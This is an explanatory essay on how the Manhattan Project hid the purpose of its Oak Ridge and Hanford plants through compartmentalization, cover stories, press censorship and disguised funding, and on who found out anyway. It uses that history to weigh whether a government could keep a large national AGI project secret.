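# Manhattan Project secrecy as a precedent for a hidden state AGI project

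## What was built at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the question it raises about AGI

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Most of the money and labor went into two industrial sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced the uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Thousands of people saw the plants up close, but very few knew what the plants made until August 6, 1945, when the United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima and announced the project.

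In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates how large such a program could become but leaves open how secret it would be. Oak Ridge and Hanford are relevant to the question of secrecy because a government building AGI would also need huge sites in full view, and it might hope to hide their purpose or the progress of the work.

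### Two sites for two materials

An atomic bomb needs a material in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others, in a very fast chain reaction. American scientists had two candidates. One was uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions and weighs a little over one percent more. The other was plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, so engineers have to make it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons in a nuclear reactor.

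In late 1942 nobody knew whether the uranium or the plutonium route would yield a bomb first. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official Department of Energy history, recounts that Groves pushed both toward full scale at once and largely skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. President Roosevelt approved the program on December 28, 1942.

The plants at Oak Ridge separated the two kinds of uranium by weight, because chemistry could not separate them. At Y-12, electromagnets bent beams of electrically charged uranium inside vacuum tanks, and the lighter atoms followed a slightly tighter curve into their own collector. Each tank collected very little, so the Army built hundreds of them. The magnets needed so much wire that the Army, short of copper, borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. By the spring of 1945, Y-12 needed almost 22,000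 workers. At K-25, a few miles away, pumps pushed a uranium gas against porous barriers that let the lighter molecules through slightly more easily. Each barrier separated so little that the plant had to repeat the step over a very long chain of stages, housed under a roof of nearly 43 acres.

The reservation around these plants covered 59,000 acres of ridges and valleys west of Knoxville, and about 3,000 residents had to leave. The ridges would help contain an explosion at any one plant. Planners first expected a town of 13,000 people, but by September 1945 it had 75,000 and was the fifth largest in Tennessee.

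The magnets and pumps also explain the demand for electricity. Reed calculates in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that Oak Ridge drew an average of about 269 megawatts in August 1945, the month of highest wartime use, or roughly 0.9 percent of all the power generated in the United States. Many accounts put the share at one-seventh. Reed traced that number to the memoir of Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the project day to day under Groves. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplied the site, because Oak Ridge could draw about 12 percent of its capacity.

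Hanford produced plutonium. Workers loaded slugs of uranium into tubes that ran through a large block of graphite, where the chain reaction turned a little of the uranium into plutonium. Other workers then dissolved the slugs and extracted the plutonium by remote control, behind thick concrete. The reaction gave off so much heat that each reactor was designed to use 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. It also made the slugs intensely radioactive, so the planners wanted a site far from towns. According to Gerber's *Legend and Legacy* (1992), in December 1942 they required a hazardous zone of at least 12 by 16 miles, with no town of 1,000 or more people within 20 miles of it. Oak Ridge was too close to Knoxville and had too little power to spare. The desert along the Columbia River had cold water, few people and electricity from the new Grand Coulee Dam.

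The Army began acquiring about 400,000 acres at Hanford and removed some 1,500 residents, according to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works*. By Gerber's count, it put up 554 buildings in 30 months, excluding housing. Recruiters brought in nearly 100,000 workers between 1943 and 1945, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. The construction camp held about 50,000 people in the summer of 1944. The first reactor started up on September 27, 1944, and the first small shipment of plutonium reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, on February 2, 1945. Groves described the expected output as a few thimblefuls a day.

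Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the whole project at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, using figures from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that took over the plants after the war. Oak Ridge accounted for $1.19 billion and Hanford for $390 million, together about five-sixths of the total. Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent. Many histories give a figure of $2.2 billion, which matches spending through 1946. Most of the money therefore went to plants that anyone could see, rather than to the laboratory that held the most closely guarded ideas.

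Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or one American in 250. This is more than the usual number suggests, because turnover was high. A once-secret Army personnel report puts peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944, but construction at Hanford had an average turnover of 20 percent a month, and contractors made around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Some people may have been hired more than once. Even so, a great many left the sites during the war with knowledge of what they had seen there.

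### What it takes to train an AI model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its day, is a long list of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers. The computer takes a stretch of text, predicts the next fragment, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later rounds the model attempts tasks such as programming, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to good results more likely. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers divide among many thousands of specialized chips. The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers pack them together in data centers with fast connections between them. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, and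 the cooling equipment uses additional power.

This processing capacity is usually called compute. Because chips differ, analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A large site's power supply is measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Berg and Ho give 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s and add a tenth for cooling and other overheads, so one gigawatt would run roughly 700,000 H100s. Oak Ridge used a little over a quarter of a gigawatt at its wartime peak, and New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average.

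In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that a US national project could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 if it gathered most of the country's AI hardware under one organization. Allowing for newer chips that do more work per watt, they estimated that this hardware would need 7.4 gigawatts, about 27 times what Oak Ridge drew. They assumed a single site because that is the hardest case for the power supply, but a project could also spread its training over several sites. The hardware would cost an average of about $230 billion a year. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US national output at its peak, which they convert to about $122 billion a year today, so their AI project would be nearly twice as large relative to the economy.

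### Three kinds of secrecy

A state AGI project here means an effort to build AGI in which a government decides when training starts and stops and controls the finished model. Such a project could try to keep three things secret.

- Secrecy of existence: outsiders do not know that the project or its sites exist, or how large they are.
- Secrecy of purpose: outsiders see the sites but do not know what they are for. They might take a data center built for AGI to be an ordinary commercial one.
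- Secrecy of progress: outsiders know the aim but not how close the project is to it. The government might, for instance, have a far more capable internal model (one that a developer uses itself and has not released) than anyone outside suspects.

Each of these secrets is kept from particular audiences. The most important are the project's own workers, its neighbors, the press, the legislature, allied governments and rival states. A project can keep a secret from one audience for years even though another has known it from the start.

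How secret Oak Ridge was depended on the audience. Workers and neighbors knew it existed, and the Tennessee legislature knew enough to refuse, early in 1943, to cede sovereignty over the land the War Department had taken. The Army did hide the place, or at least its size, from people farther away. Atlas Obscura's *How the Manhattan Project’s Nuclear Suburb Stayed Secret* notes that official maps left the town out. Army intelligence also cut in two the negative of a photograph taken at a war-bond rally at K-25 in December 1944. It allowed one part into print and kept the part that showed the plant classified until after the war.

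Most of the people who worked at the site did not know its purpose. According to Gosling, many learned what they had been making from the radio news of Hiroshima. Martin Moeller, a museum curator who organized an exhibition on the project's towns, told Atlas Obscura that people "saw stuff, certainly" but probably chose not to wonder about it. He attributed this to patriotism and to ignorance, since hardly anyone could imagine a bomb that needed so little material. Britain, an ally, did know the purpose because it sent scientists to work on the project.

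Progress was harder still to judge from outside, even for someone who knew the aim. In December 1943 Groves had to shut down the first group of Y-12 tanks after its magnet coils shorted out. By the end of February 1944 the second group had produced about 200 grams of uranium, enriched to only 12 percent and far short of what a bomb required. K-25 still had no working barrier. Construction continued anyway, and an observer who judged by it would have thought the bomb much closer than it was. The Americans made a similar mistake about Germany. They knew that German scientists were studying fission, and they feared a German bomb until an intelligence mission in 1944 found that the program had made almost no progress.

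### The argument from precedent

The case for thinking that a government could repeat this with AGI has three premises.

1. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were visible, yet their purpose stayed secret.
2. This was due to conditions that a state can create again.
3. An AGI project is like the wartime plants in the respects that matter for secrecy.

Therefore a state could hide the aim or the progress of an AGI project while its buildings and power lines stood in plain view.

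The conclusion leaves out secrecy of existence because the first premise already grants that people could see the plants. Each premise needs a separate test, since the argument fails if any one of them is false (though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason). The first is a claim about wartime history, and testing it means checking which audiences found out, and when. The second is a claim about causes. Moeller's explanation is patriotism and ignorance, and the record of other secret state programs can help show whether other conditions mattered more. Testing the third means comparing the wartime plants with current AI projects on what outsiders can learn about a data center from satellite images and public filings, how many people know what goes on inside, and what those people are likely to do with the knowledge.

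## How the plants' purpose was kept secret

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the project's security officers thought total secrecy unlikely in so large a program. They set out to protect the scientific ideas, the industrial methods and the military aim, which meant giving up much of the secrecy about the program's existence to concentrate on hiding its purpose. Their methods worked on different audiences, and some depended on the war more than others.

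### Remote sites and a "demolition range"

The sites were remote for safety as much as for secrecy. Henry Stimson gave both reasons for the size and isolation of Oak Ridge in his August 1945 *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*. Distance and fences kept neighbors from seeing inside the plants, and guards screened visitors at the gates.

But the Army first had to remove the people who lived there. At Oak Ridge it told them that it needed the land for a "demolition range". Moeller, the curator, told Atlas Obscura that the story worked well because anyone who thought of staying could expect to live beside constant explosions. It was also a good cover story because it explained most of what a neighbor could see at the start, including the evictions, the fences and the soldiers.

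Hanford went less smoothly. The land seizure led to court cases, and resentment grew in the spring of 1943 when Du Pont, the chemical company that built and ran the plant, looked for housing for thousands of workers. Local newspapers criticized the project and rumors spread. Lieutenant Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army engineer in charge, and his staff had to tour the service clubs of nearby towns to calm people down. So the land seizure helped hide what went on inside the plants, but it also made the neighbors curious about them.

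### One task per worker

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". It meant that people could have only the classified information their own jobs required. Supervisors organized employees into small teams where possible and forbade them to inspect or discuss the work of other teams. Groves applied the rule regardless of rank, including to Army officers, executive branch officials and members of Congress.

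The Army also limited what its own suppliers knew. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no recipient could see much of the overall design. It required manufacturers to make a piece of equipment in one place and assemble it in another. When the plants were ready to run, managers split orders for raw materials among several firms so that none could easily work out what the materials were for.

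The women who ran the enrichment machines at Y-12 are the best-known example. The beam of charged uranium in each machine needed constant adjustment, and the women helped to focus it by hand. Wellerstein, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, suspects that the managers would have liked to automate this but had no time. An operator needed to know only what a good reading looked like and which control would restore it, so the Army could train her without telling her that the tank held uranium, that the machine was separating two kinds of it, or what the lighter kind was for.

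Army officials also gave workers at Y-12 a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and warned them that they were being told only so that they could do their jobs. This probably protected the secret better than silence would have. A worker who believes she already knows the secret has less reason to look for it, and if she talks, she passes on false information.

Other jobs at Oak Ridge were just as narrow. In a 1947 radio program, Bill Ragan described spending three years watching a dial, probably at K-25. When the hand reached 100, he turned a valve and it fell back to zero. Then he turned another valve and it climbed again. Mary Anne Bufard worked in a laundry, where she held each clean uniform up to an instrument and sent it back if she heard clicking. She learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that she had been checking for radioactive contamination.

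Compartmentalization could not stop workers from noticing smokestacks that never smoked (they were air intakes) and railroad cars that arrived full and left empty. The empty cars were a clue, since the plants took in uranium by the carload and produced very small amounts of bomb material. But only someone who already knew about separating uranium would have recognized it. To most workers, the place seemed to make nothing. One man told his manager, George Turner, that something funny was going on and that he was leaving.

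Turner had to assure people that their work was important without knowing what it was himself. The association that ran recreation at Oak Ridge reported that workers never saw the results of their labor and had nothing to take pride in. It responded with a sports program that included 81 softball teams in ten leagues. The secrecy also led to rumors. According to one, Eleanor Roosevelt was building Oak Ridge as a model socialist community, a prototype for a communist America.

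### Compartments between scientists

The same policy hindered scientists more, because they needed each other's results. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, whose Chicago laboratory worked on the reactors, to settle what their two groups could tell each other. Their agreement named the people who could exchange information and specified how they could do it. It barred discussion of some subjects altogether, including the production reactors and the timetables for various parts of the work, which limited what even the project's own scientists knew about its progress.

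Many of them thought the policy did serious damage. Edward Condon, a physicist who had come from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month and said that working this way was like having "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because nobody put together the facts showing that uranium-235 could be produced in sufficient quantity. His claim is hard to check. The delay he described must have come mostly before Groves took charge in late 1942, since the government had already decided to produce uranium-235 by then. If Szilard was right, even the looser compartments of the earlier civilian committees were enough to delay the work.

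James Franck, a physicist who disliked the system too, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said that it had wasted talent and precious time. Groves disagreed about the waste, because he thought compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. That may well be true of someone watching a dial, but it is less plausible for a physicist working on a problem that someone in Chicago has already solved.

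The British, who were allies and partners in the research, found that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from them. Under the policy, the Americans could exclude a partner without having to say that they didn't trust it.

### Names that gave nothing away

Code names concealed the project from people who saw its mail, contracts or road signs. Los Alamos was called Site Y, and Compton was called "A. H. Comas". The works at Oak Ridge were named after Clinton, the nearest sizeable town. Officials picked "Oak Ridge" for the residential area because it sounded rural and unspecific, according to HowStuffWorks' *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. Buildings in the town had numbers or code names instead of signs, and the buses ran to places called X-10, K-25 and Y-12.

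Physicists could have quickly guessed what some of the codes meant. Plutonium, for example, was "94", its atomic number, which would have been a strong clue in a document about uranium. The codes worked much better on people without technical knowledge, such as mail clerks and bus drivers.

### Asking the press to keep quiet

The United States had a wartime Office of Censorship, run by Byron Price, a former news editor at the Associated Press. It mostly asked newspapers and radio stations to censor themselves. Time magazine reported that Price's first rules for the press were all labeled "requests". They listed 105 subjects to avoid without official approval, from the weather to the exact type of goods in a war contract. The office's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) gave station managers a guide for censoring their own programs. A Knoxville newspaper therefore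 had reason not to print what any local war plant was making.

In February 1943 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, proposed adding atomic energy to the forbidden subjects. Groves and the head of Army intelligence, General George Strong, opposed this at first because they feared it might do more harm than good. Their worry was reasonable, since asking every editor in the country not to mention uranium would reveal that the government cared about it. Nathaniel Howard, Price's assistant director and a former newspaper editor, insisted that there was no other way to keep the press quiet, and the generals reluctantly gave in.

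At first the Army did not trust even the censors with the secret. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017), an article on wartime censorship of fiction, says that the Office of Censorship first learned of the atomic program on March 30, 1943, after the press began mentioning the construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford more often. A few days later the British let slip that saboteurs had blown up a plant in Norway that made heavy water, a form of water useful in some reactors. The *New York Times* explained that heavy water might lead to a weapon. That was the immediate cause of the request that followed.

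Price sent the notice on June 28, 1943, to about 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station. He presented it as an extension of an existing rule against discussing new or secret weapons. Editors were now to avoid mentioning atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, and military uses of radium, heavy water and cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles). They were also to avoid a list of elements that included uranium, thorium and deuterium. The list also included ytterbium and hafnium, which were not bomb materials and probably helped to hide the ones that were. The National Counterintelligence Center's version of the list includes plutonium where another version has polonium. Polonium seems much more likely, because the discovery of plutonium was itself a secret and Price is unlikely to have revealed it to 13,000 newspapers.

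The request kept the plants' purpose from the general public and from any foreign agent who read American newspapers. But Price's small staff could not read everything before it was printed, and by September 1944 the Manhattan Project had listed 77 violations. Army security staff did their own checking, usually after publication, and eventually covered about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines.

The policy was deliberately looser near the plants. The Office of Censorship advised the Army that total silence about Hanford would attract more attention than a little ordinary local news. Newspapers in Washington State could therefore report the evictions and court cases, as long as they did not give the reason for them or connect Hanford with the project's other sites. Officers visited local editors and broadcasters to explain this. In return for the papers' cooperation, Matthias promised to give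 them any news they could use and to let them know when the whole story came out. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him as saying that he kept the promise on the day of the first bomb. Such an offer depends on the secret ending soon enough that editors are willing to wait.

Los Alamos was different. It was isolated and under military administration, so the Army tried to keep it out of the papers entirely.

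### Money under a dull heading

The Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending, so a project that cost hundreds of millions of dollars needed legislators to approve the money. At first the Army avoided a vote on the project itself by paying for the bomb from funds that Congress had already approved for the engineers under the heading "Engineer Service-Army". President Roosevelt's original directive for the project provided for this.

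This worked only while the sums were modest. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and they decided they had to tell a few members of Congress. On February 18, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders in Rayburn's office. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. Seven of the 531 members of Congress now knew what the money was for, and they promised to get it approved without any discussion of its purpose.

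Congressional leaders listed the project's funding under "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*, traced the episode and described it in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, which puts the sum at $800 million. She says that as a reporter in 1944 she would not have looked twice at the phrase. Congress seems to have overlooked it too, since Edmondson found no questions about that line in either house's floor debates on the bill. The leaders also took care to leave few traces. One senator was invited to a meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his own staff where he was going.

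Some members of Congress did get suspicious. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in war production, asked about the spending in 1943. Stimson in effect told him to trust the War Department. Truman got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, notes that it lasted no more than 45 minutes and that Truman complained about having to read the report.

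Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He often turned up at military sites, at his own expense, to look for waste. According to Edmondson, he became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in or say why. War Department officials talked him out of a visit in late 1943. In February 1945 he said that he had heard rumors of extravagance and refused to approve the next year's money until he knew more. Stimson and another congressman persuaded him not to object on the House floor, but they had to promise him a visit to some of the project's outlying installations. In May he and four colleagues from the House Appropriations Committee spent two days touring Oak Ridge.

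The hidden funding kept the project's existence and purpose secret from almost all of Congress, but by the end this secrecy was becoming harder to maintain. After the trouble with Engel, Stimson and Groves expected more and more members to demand information. The project was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year with no visible results, and seven legislators probably could not have put off the others' questions for many more years.

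### Did the electricity give it away?

A plant's operators cannot hide heavy power use from their utility. How much this revealed about Oak Ridge depends on how its demand compared with that of other users, so the popular claim that it used one-seventh of the nation's electricity is worth checking. The claim appears in Gosling and on a National Park Service sign near the site, *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

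The calculation behind Reed's much lower share is short:

- All the plants at Oak Ridge together used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, the highest month of the war. August has 744 hours, so the average was 269 megawatts.
- The supply lines could deliver up to 310 megawatts, 200 of them to Y-12. The momentary peak, for which Reed gives no figure, probably lay somewhere between 269 and 310.
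- The United States generated an average of 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year from 1943 to 1945, or about 22.7 billion a month.
- 200 million divided by 22.7 billion is 0.9 percent.

The popular claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the country's power, or about 14 percent, is roughly sixteen times too high. National generation averaged some 31,100 megawatts, so one-seventh would have been over 4,400 megawatts. The whole Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had a capacity of only 2,507 megawatts in August 1945. Oak Ridge also had its own power plant next to K-25, which the Department of Energy (2013) lists at 238 megawatts. Even if that plant had run at full output and the site had also drawn a full 310 megawatts from the lines, it would have used less than 2 percent of the country's power.

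The secrecy is a less remarkable precedent because Oak Ridge used one percent of the nation's electricity, not a seventh. The purpose of that one percent was also easier to hide while demand was rising everywhere. Albion Alumni's *Electrical Power*, a page on wartime production, reports that American generation grew from 161.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 1939 to 279.5 billion in 1944, as the country built shipyards and plants for aluminum, magnesium, synthetic rubber and arms. A full year at Oak Ridge's August 1945 rate would have come to about 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, or 2 percent of that increase. The country never had to ration power during the war, so nobody had a shortage to blame on Oak Ridge.

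Aluminum production was an especially good cover. Smelters run a strong electric current day and night to separate the metal from its ore, so by 1943 new plants with a huge, steady demand for power were a familiar sight. A smelter's meter readings need not look very different from those of a building full of electromagnets.

Oak Ridge stood out within the Tennessee Valley because it could draw about an eighth of TVA's capacity. But TVA had other war customers, and according to ibiblio's *Tennessee Valley Authority*, it was itself producing ammonium nitrate for explosives, phosphorus for chemical warfare and an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Another large military customer was therefore not unusual. TVA could judge the size of Oak Ridge about as well as any outsider, yet according to the utility's own history, even its chairman did not know what the power was for until August 1945.

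### What the government made and what it found

Whether another government could do all this again depends on which of the conditions were the government's own work. It created these:

- Compartments, including the divided blueprints and orders.
- Fenced, remote sites with false explanations and bland names.
- Funding under general headings, with a few legislators in on the secret.
- A press request that covered atomic energy, and staff to check for violations.

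Others were already there when the project began, or came from the war and the physics:

- Total war, which made people willing to keep secrets and to stop asking questions.
- Many other secret or restricted war plants, so that one more attracted little notice.
- A public that had not heard of any American atomic bomb program.
- Work that the Army could divide into simple tasks, with a product small enough to leave almost unseen.

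Many people had read about atomic bombs, so Moeller's view that nobody could imagine one, the third item on the second list, needs some qualification. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, and for the next 25 years newspapers, magazines and comic strips used the idea to frighten their readers. In 1940 the *New York Times* reported that Germany had put nearly 200 scientists to work on uranium. But Americans had no reason to connect these stories with a construction site near Knoxville, and censorship helped keep it that way. After Pearl Harbor, the phrase "uranium atom" almost vanished from the *Times* until 1944.

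Total war probably mattered most, because several of the government's measures depended on it. The Army sometimes threatened workers with the Espionage Act. But according to the project's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the grounds for protecting information were largely patriotism and loyalty to the men who were fighting. Security officers had to appeal to these feelings because compartmentalization prevented them from telling workers what they were protecting, so they had to ask workers to take its importance on faith. Editors followed Price's requests because there was a war on. In peacetime, a letter asking 13,000 newspapers not to mention uranium would itself have been front-page news. The war was also why most members of Congress accepted their leaders' word.

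Compartmentalization and hidden funding depended much less on the war. Compartmentalization became standard in American security programs in the decades that followed. Edmondson cites Tim Weiner, a reporter who wrote a book on secret military spending, as viewing the 1944 "expediting production" line as the first American "black budget", meaning money that Congress votes under a heading that conceals its use. The practice spread to many other activities during the Cold War and continues today. A government that wanted to hide the purpose of a large plant could therefore still divide up the work and disguise the spending, but it would find it much harder to get the same silence from editors or the same lack of curiosity from everyone who drove past.

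## Who found out during the war

On August 9, 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the *New York Times* reported that Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, had called the atomic bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". Price's office had helped keep the secret, so he was hardly a neutral judge. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes the phrase but disputes it. Whether Price was right depends on which people the secret was meant to be kept from.

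The project kept its secret best from its own workers. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 percent of them knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy. That would have been about 1,250 people at the wartime peak of employment.

### Loose talk

The Army kept a count of leaks, which FAS found in the project's official history. From September 1943, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. They also investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) describes the espionage cases as confirmed, but the official history calls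 them suspected.

Few of the suspected sabotage cases proved to be sabotage. When the first magnets failed at Y-12, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system. Someone, probably a disgruntled employee, did drive nails through power cables at K-25. The National Counterintelligence Center knows of no wartime sabotage at the project that investigators definitely traced to enemy agents.

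Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* describes several. In the fall of 1944, a contractor's employee on his way to Oak Ridge stopped at Penn Station in New York to telephone his wife and left behind a file of secret engineering details. A security agent found it at the information booth, and the firm fired him. A secretary at Oak Ridge lost her job after she wrote to her uncle that "the product" would soon end the war and then dropped the letter on a bus. Some suspected leaks were false alarms. When several ministers preached about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to *Startling Power*, a religious pamphlet that described the Holy Spirit as far more dynamic than exploding atoms.

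The figure of 1,500 cases is easy to misread because it includes sermons as well as lost files, and because it depended on how hard security officers looked as well as on how much people talked. If about half a million people worked on the bomb, there were roughly three cases for every thousand of them. That seemingly low rate can't include the leaks that nobody noticed, which turned out to be much more serious.

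### A columnist on vacation

Wellerstein told WQXR, a New York radio station, that every couple of weeks some major newspaper ran a story that violated Price's request on atomic subjects. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article he considers the most damaging. John W. Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, came home from a vacation in New Mexico with a story about a "mystery city". His paper printed it on March 13, 1944, under the headline "Forbidden City".

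Raper named Los Alamos and put its population at 5,000 to 6,000. He described the fence, the mounted patrols, the three armed soldiers who stopped each car at the gate and the two jeeps that then escorted it. He wrote that the power plant and waterworks could serve a city twice as large. He identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge, listed his degrees and his post as a professor of physics, and added that West Coast newspapers called him "the Second Einstein". He had also heard that no mechanic there could finish a piece of work and that each had to pass it half-made to the next, which was an exaggerated but recognizable account of compartmentalization.

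Raper gave his readers several local theories about the purpose of Los Alamos. Thousands of people believed that Oppenheimer was preparing a poison gas in case Hitler used one first. Others thought he was developing explosives, and some of them reported hearing tremendous blasts. Wellerstein thinks these may have been early experiments on implosion, a bomb design in which ordinary explosives crush a ball of plutonium. Raper was most interested in a story about a beam that would stop the engines of German planes and make them fall from the sky. Drivers near Los Alamos had supposedly lost their motors and radios for 15 or 20 minutes at a time. Raper asked whether any of these drivers had told the story themselves, but it had always come from a friend.

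Raper also got some simpler things wrong. He put Los Alamos 53 miles east of Santa Fe, but it is 35 miles to the northwest. He wrote that hardly anyone could leave, although many of the staff went into town for shopping and weekends. He never mentioned uranium or atomic energy.

Wellerstein ranks the article as the worst leak because it combined the name and approximate size of a heavily guarded laboratory with reports of explosions there and of a theoretical physicist in charge. A spy already looking for an American atomic bomb would have had good reason to follow it up.

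Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, the post's commander, complained to Groves that the newspaper had shown no sense of responsibility, and hoped it would lose some privileges. His head of security thought nobody could have prevented the leak, since Raper had probably combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Thousands of local construction workers had worked at Los Alamos. Ashbridge also reported that the late director of the boys' school that once occupied the site had said everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some kind of scientific project, but people lost interest after several months of learning nothing more. If he was right, this loss of interest helped the Army protect the secret.

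Groves kept other papers from picking up the story, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* from running a follow-up about atom-smashing research on the West Coast. Investigators interviewed Raper. Groves considered having him drafted and sent to fight in the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

### "Deadline" and the open secret in Washington

In the same month, *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill. Its hero is an agent of the "Seilla" who drops behind the lines of the "Sixa" to destroy their atomic bomb (the names are "Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards). A member of the resistance captures him, and over many pages he explains his mission, how to separate uranium-235, and how to design the bomb and its fuse.

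On March 8, Arthur Riley of the Army's Counter-Intelligence Corps appeared unannounced at the office of the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, according to the website Flying Cars and Food Pills. Cartmill told investigators that he took most of the technical material directly from Campbell's letters and the rest from his own general knowledge, according to the Lynceans website. John Cowan, a reader who commented on Wellerstein's article, notes that Campbell worked entirely from unclassified sources. Cowan adds, without giving a source, that Campbell noticed from his subscribers' changes of address that some secret technical project was under way at Los Alamos.

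An editor with a good grasp of the published physics could work out the general idea of the bomb. The Army could still hide that the United States was building one, where the work was happening and how far along it was. But in Washington it only partly hid the project's existence. History News Network quotes Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" there before August 1945.

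One of the Army's leak cases shows that an outsider could infer the project's purpose from public physics and the existence of a very large site. At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when the country "would use the atomic bomb". He added that about ten pounds of uranium-235 would be enough to end the war, and that several thousand people were working on it in Tennessee. When agents questioned him, he said that he had heard a lecture on atomic power at Harvard in 1942 and read speculative articles in technical magazines. He said anyone who traveled for the government knew there was a great secret project in Tennessee, and he had assumed it was developing atomic power.

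The University of California managed Los Alamos, but its president did not know what the laboratory did. He guessed wrong, and gave a speech about a big secret laboratory working on a death ray that would end the war overnight.

It is less clear how much these people knew. In replies to readers of his article, Wellerstein distinguishes between having a hunch about an atomic bomb and believing that one would be ready within a few years. He thinks the greatest surprise in 1945 was that the government had committed to building the bomb so soon. Most physicists already knew that a bomb might be possible. People in Washington therefore probably knew less about the project's progress than about its purpose.

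### How the Soviet Union found out

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov concluded from a gap in the scientific journals that the Americans must be working on a nuclear program, as Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* In April 1940, the US National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most of the country's scientists to withhold papers on uranium fission. That same year, Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without any outside cause, an important result that he expected other physicists to respond to. In 1942 he noticed that nobody was citing his paper, and that nobody abroad was publishing on fission at all. He wrote to Stalin that year in support of nuclear research, according to the Nuclear Museum's timeline of his life.

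The inference works because physicists were unlikely to have all lost interest in fission at once, a few years after its discovery. The Americans had kept their results from foreign readers, but the silence was itself a clue that the results mattered. (AI developers that stop publishing leave the same kind of gap.)

Stalin's government already had better evidence than Flerov's letter. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence reported shortly after the German invasion of June 1941 that Britain and the United States were starting large efforts to build a fission weapon. Stalin began a small program in late 1942 or early 1943. An editor's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet atomic project, attributes that decision to both the intelligence reports and prodding from Soviet scientists.

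The Soviet Union, a wartime ally, had a large diplomatic staff in the United States and could recruit among American Communists. In October 1942, a party leader on the West Coast advised a member who worked at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, to keep the job and learn about the laboratory's secret work. That employee and others at the laboratory passed information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The FBI and the Army knew about this by February 1943. The laboratory fired the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless jobs where it could watch them.

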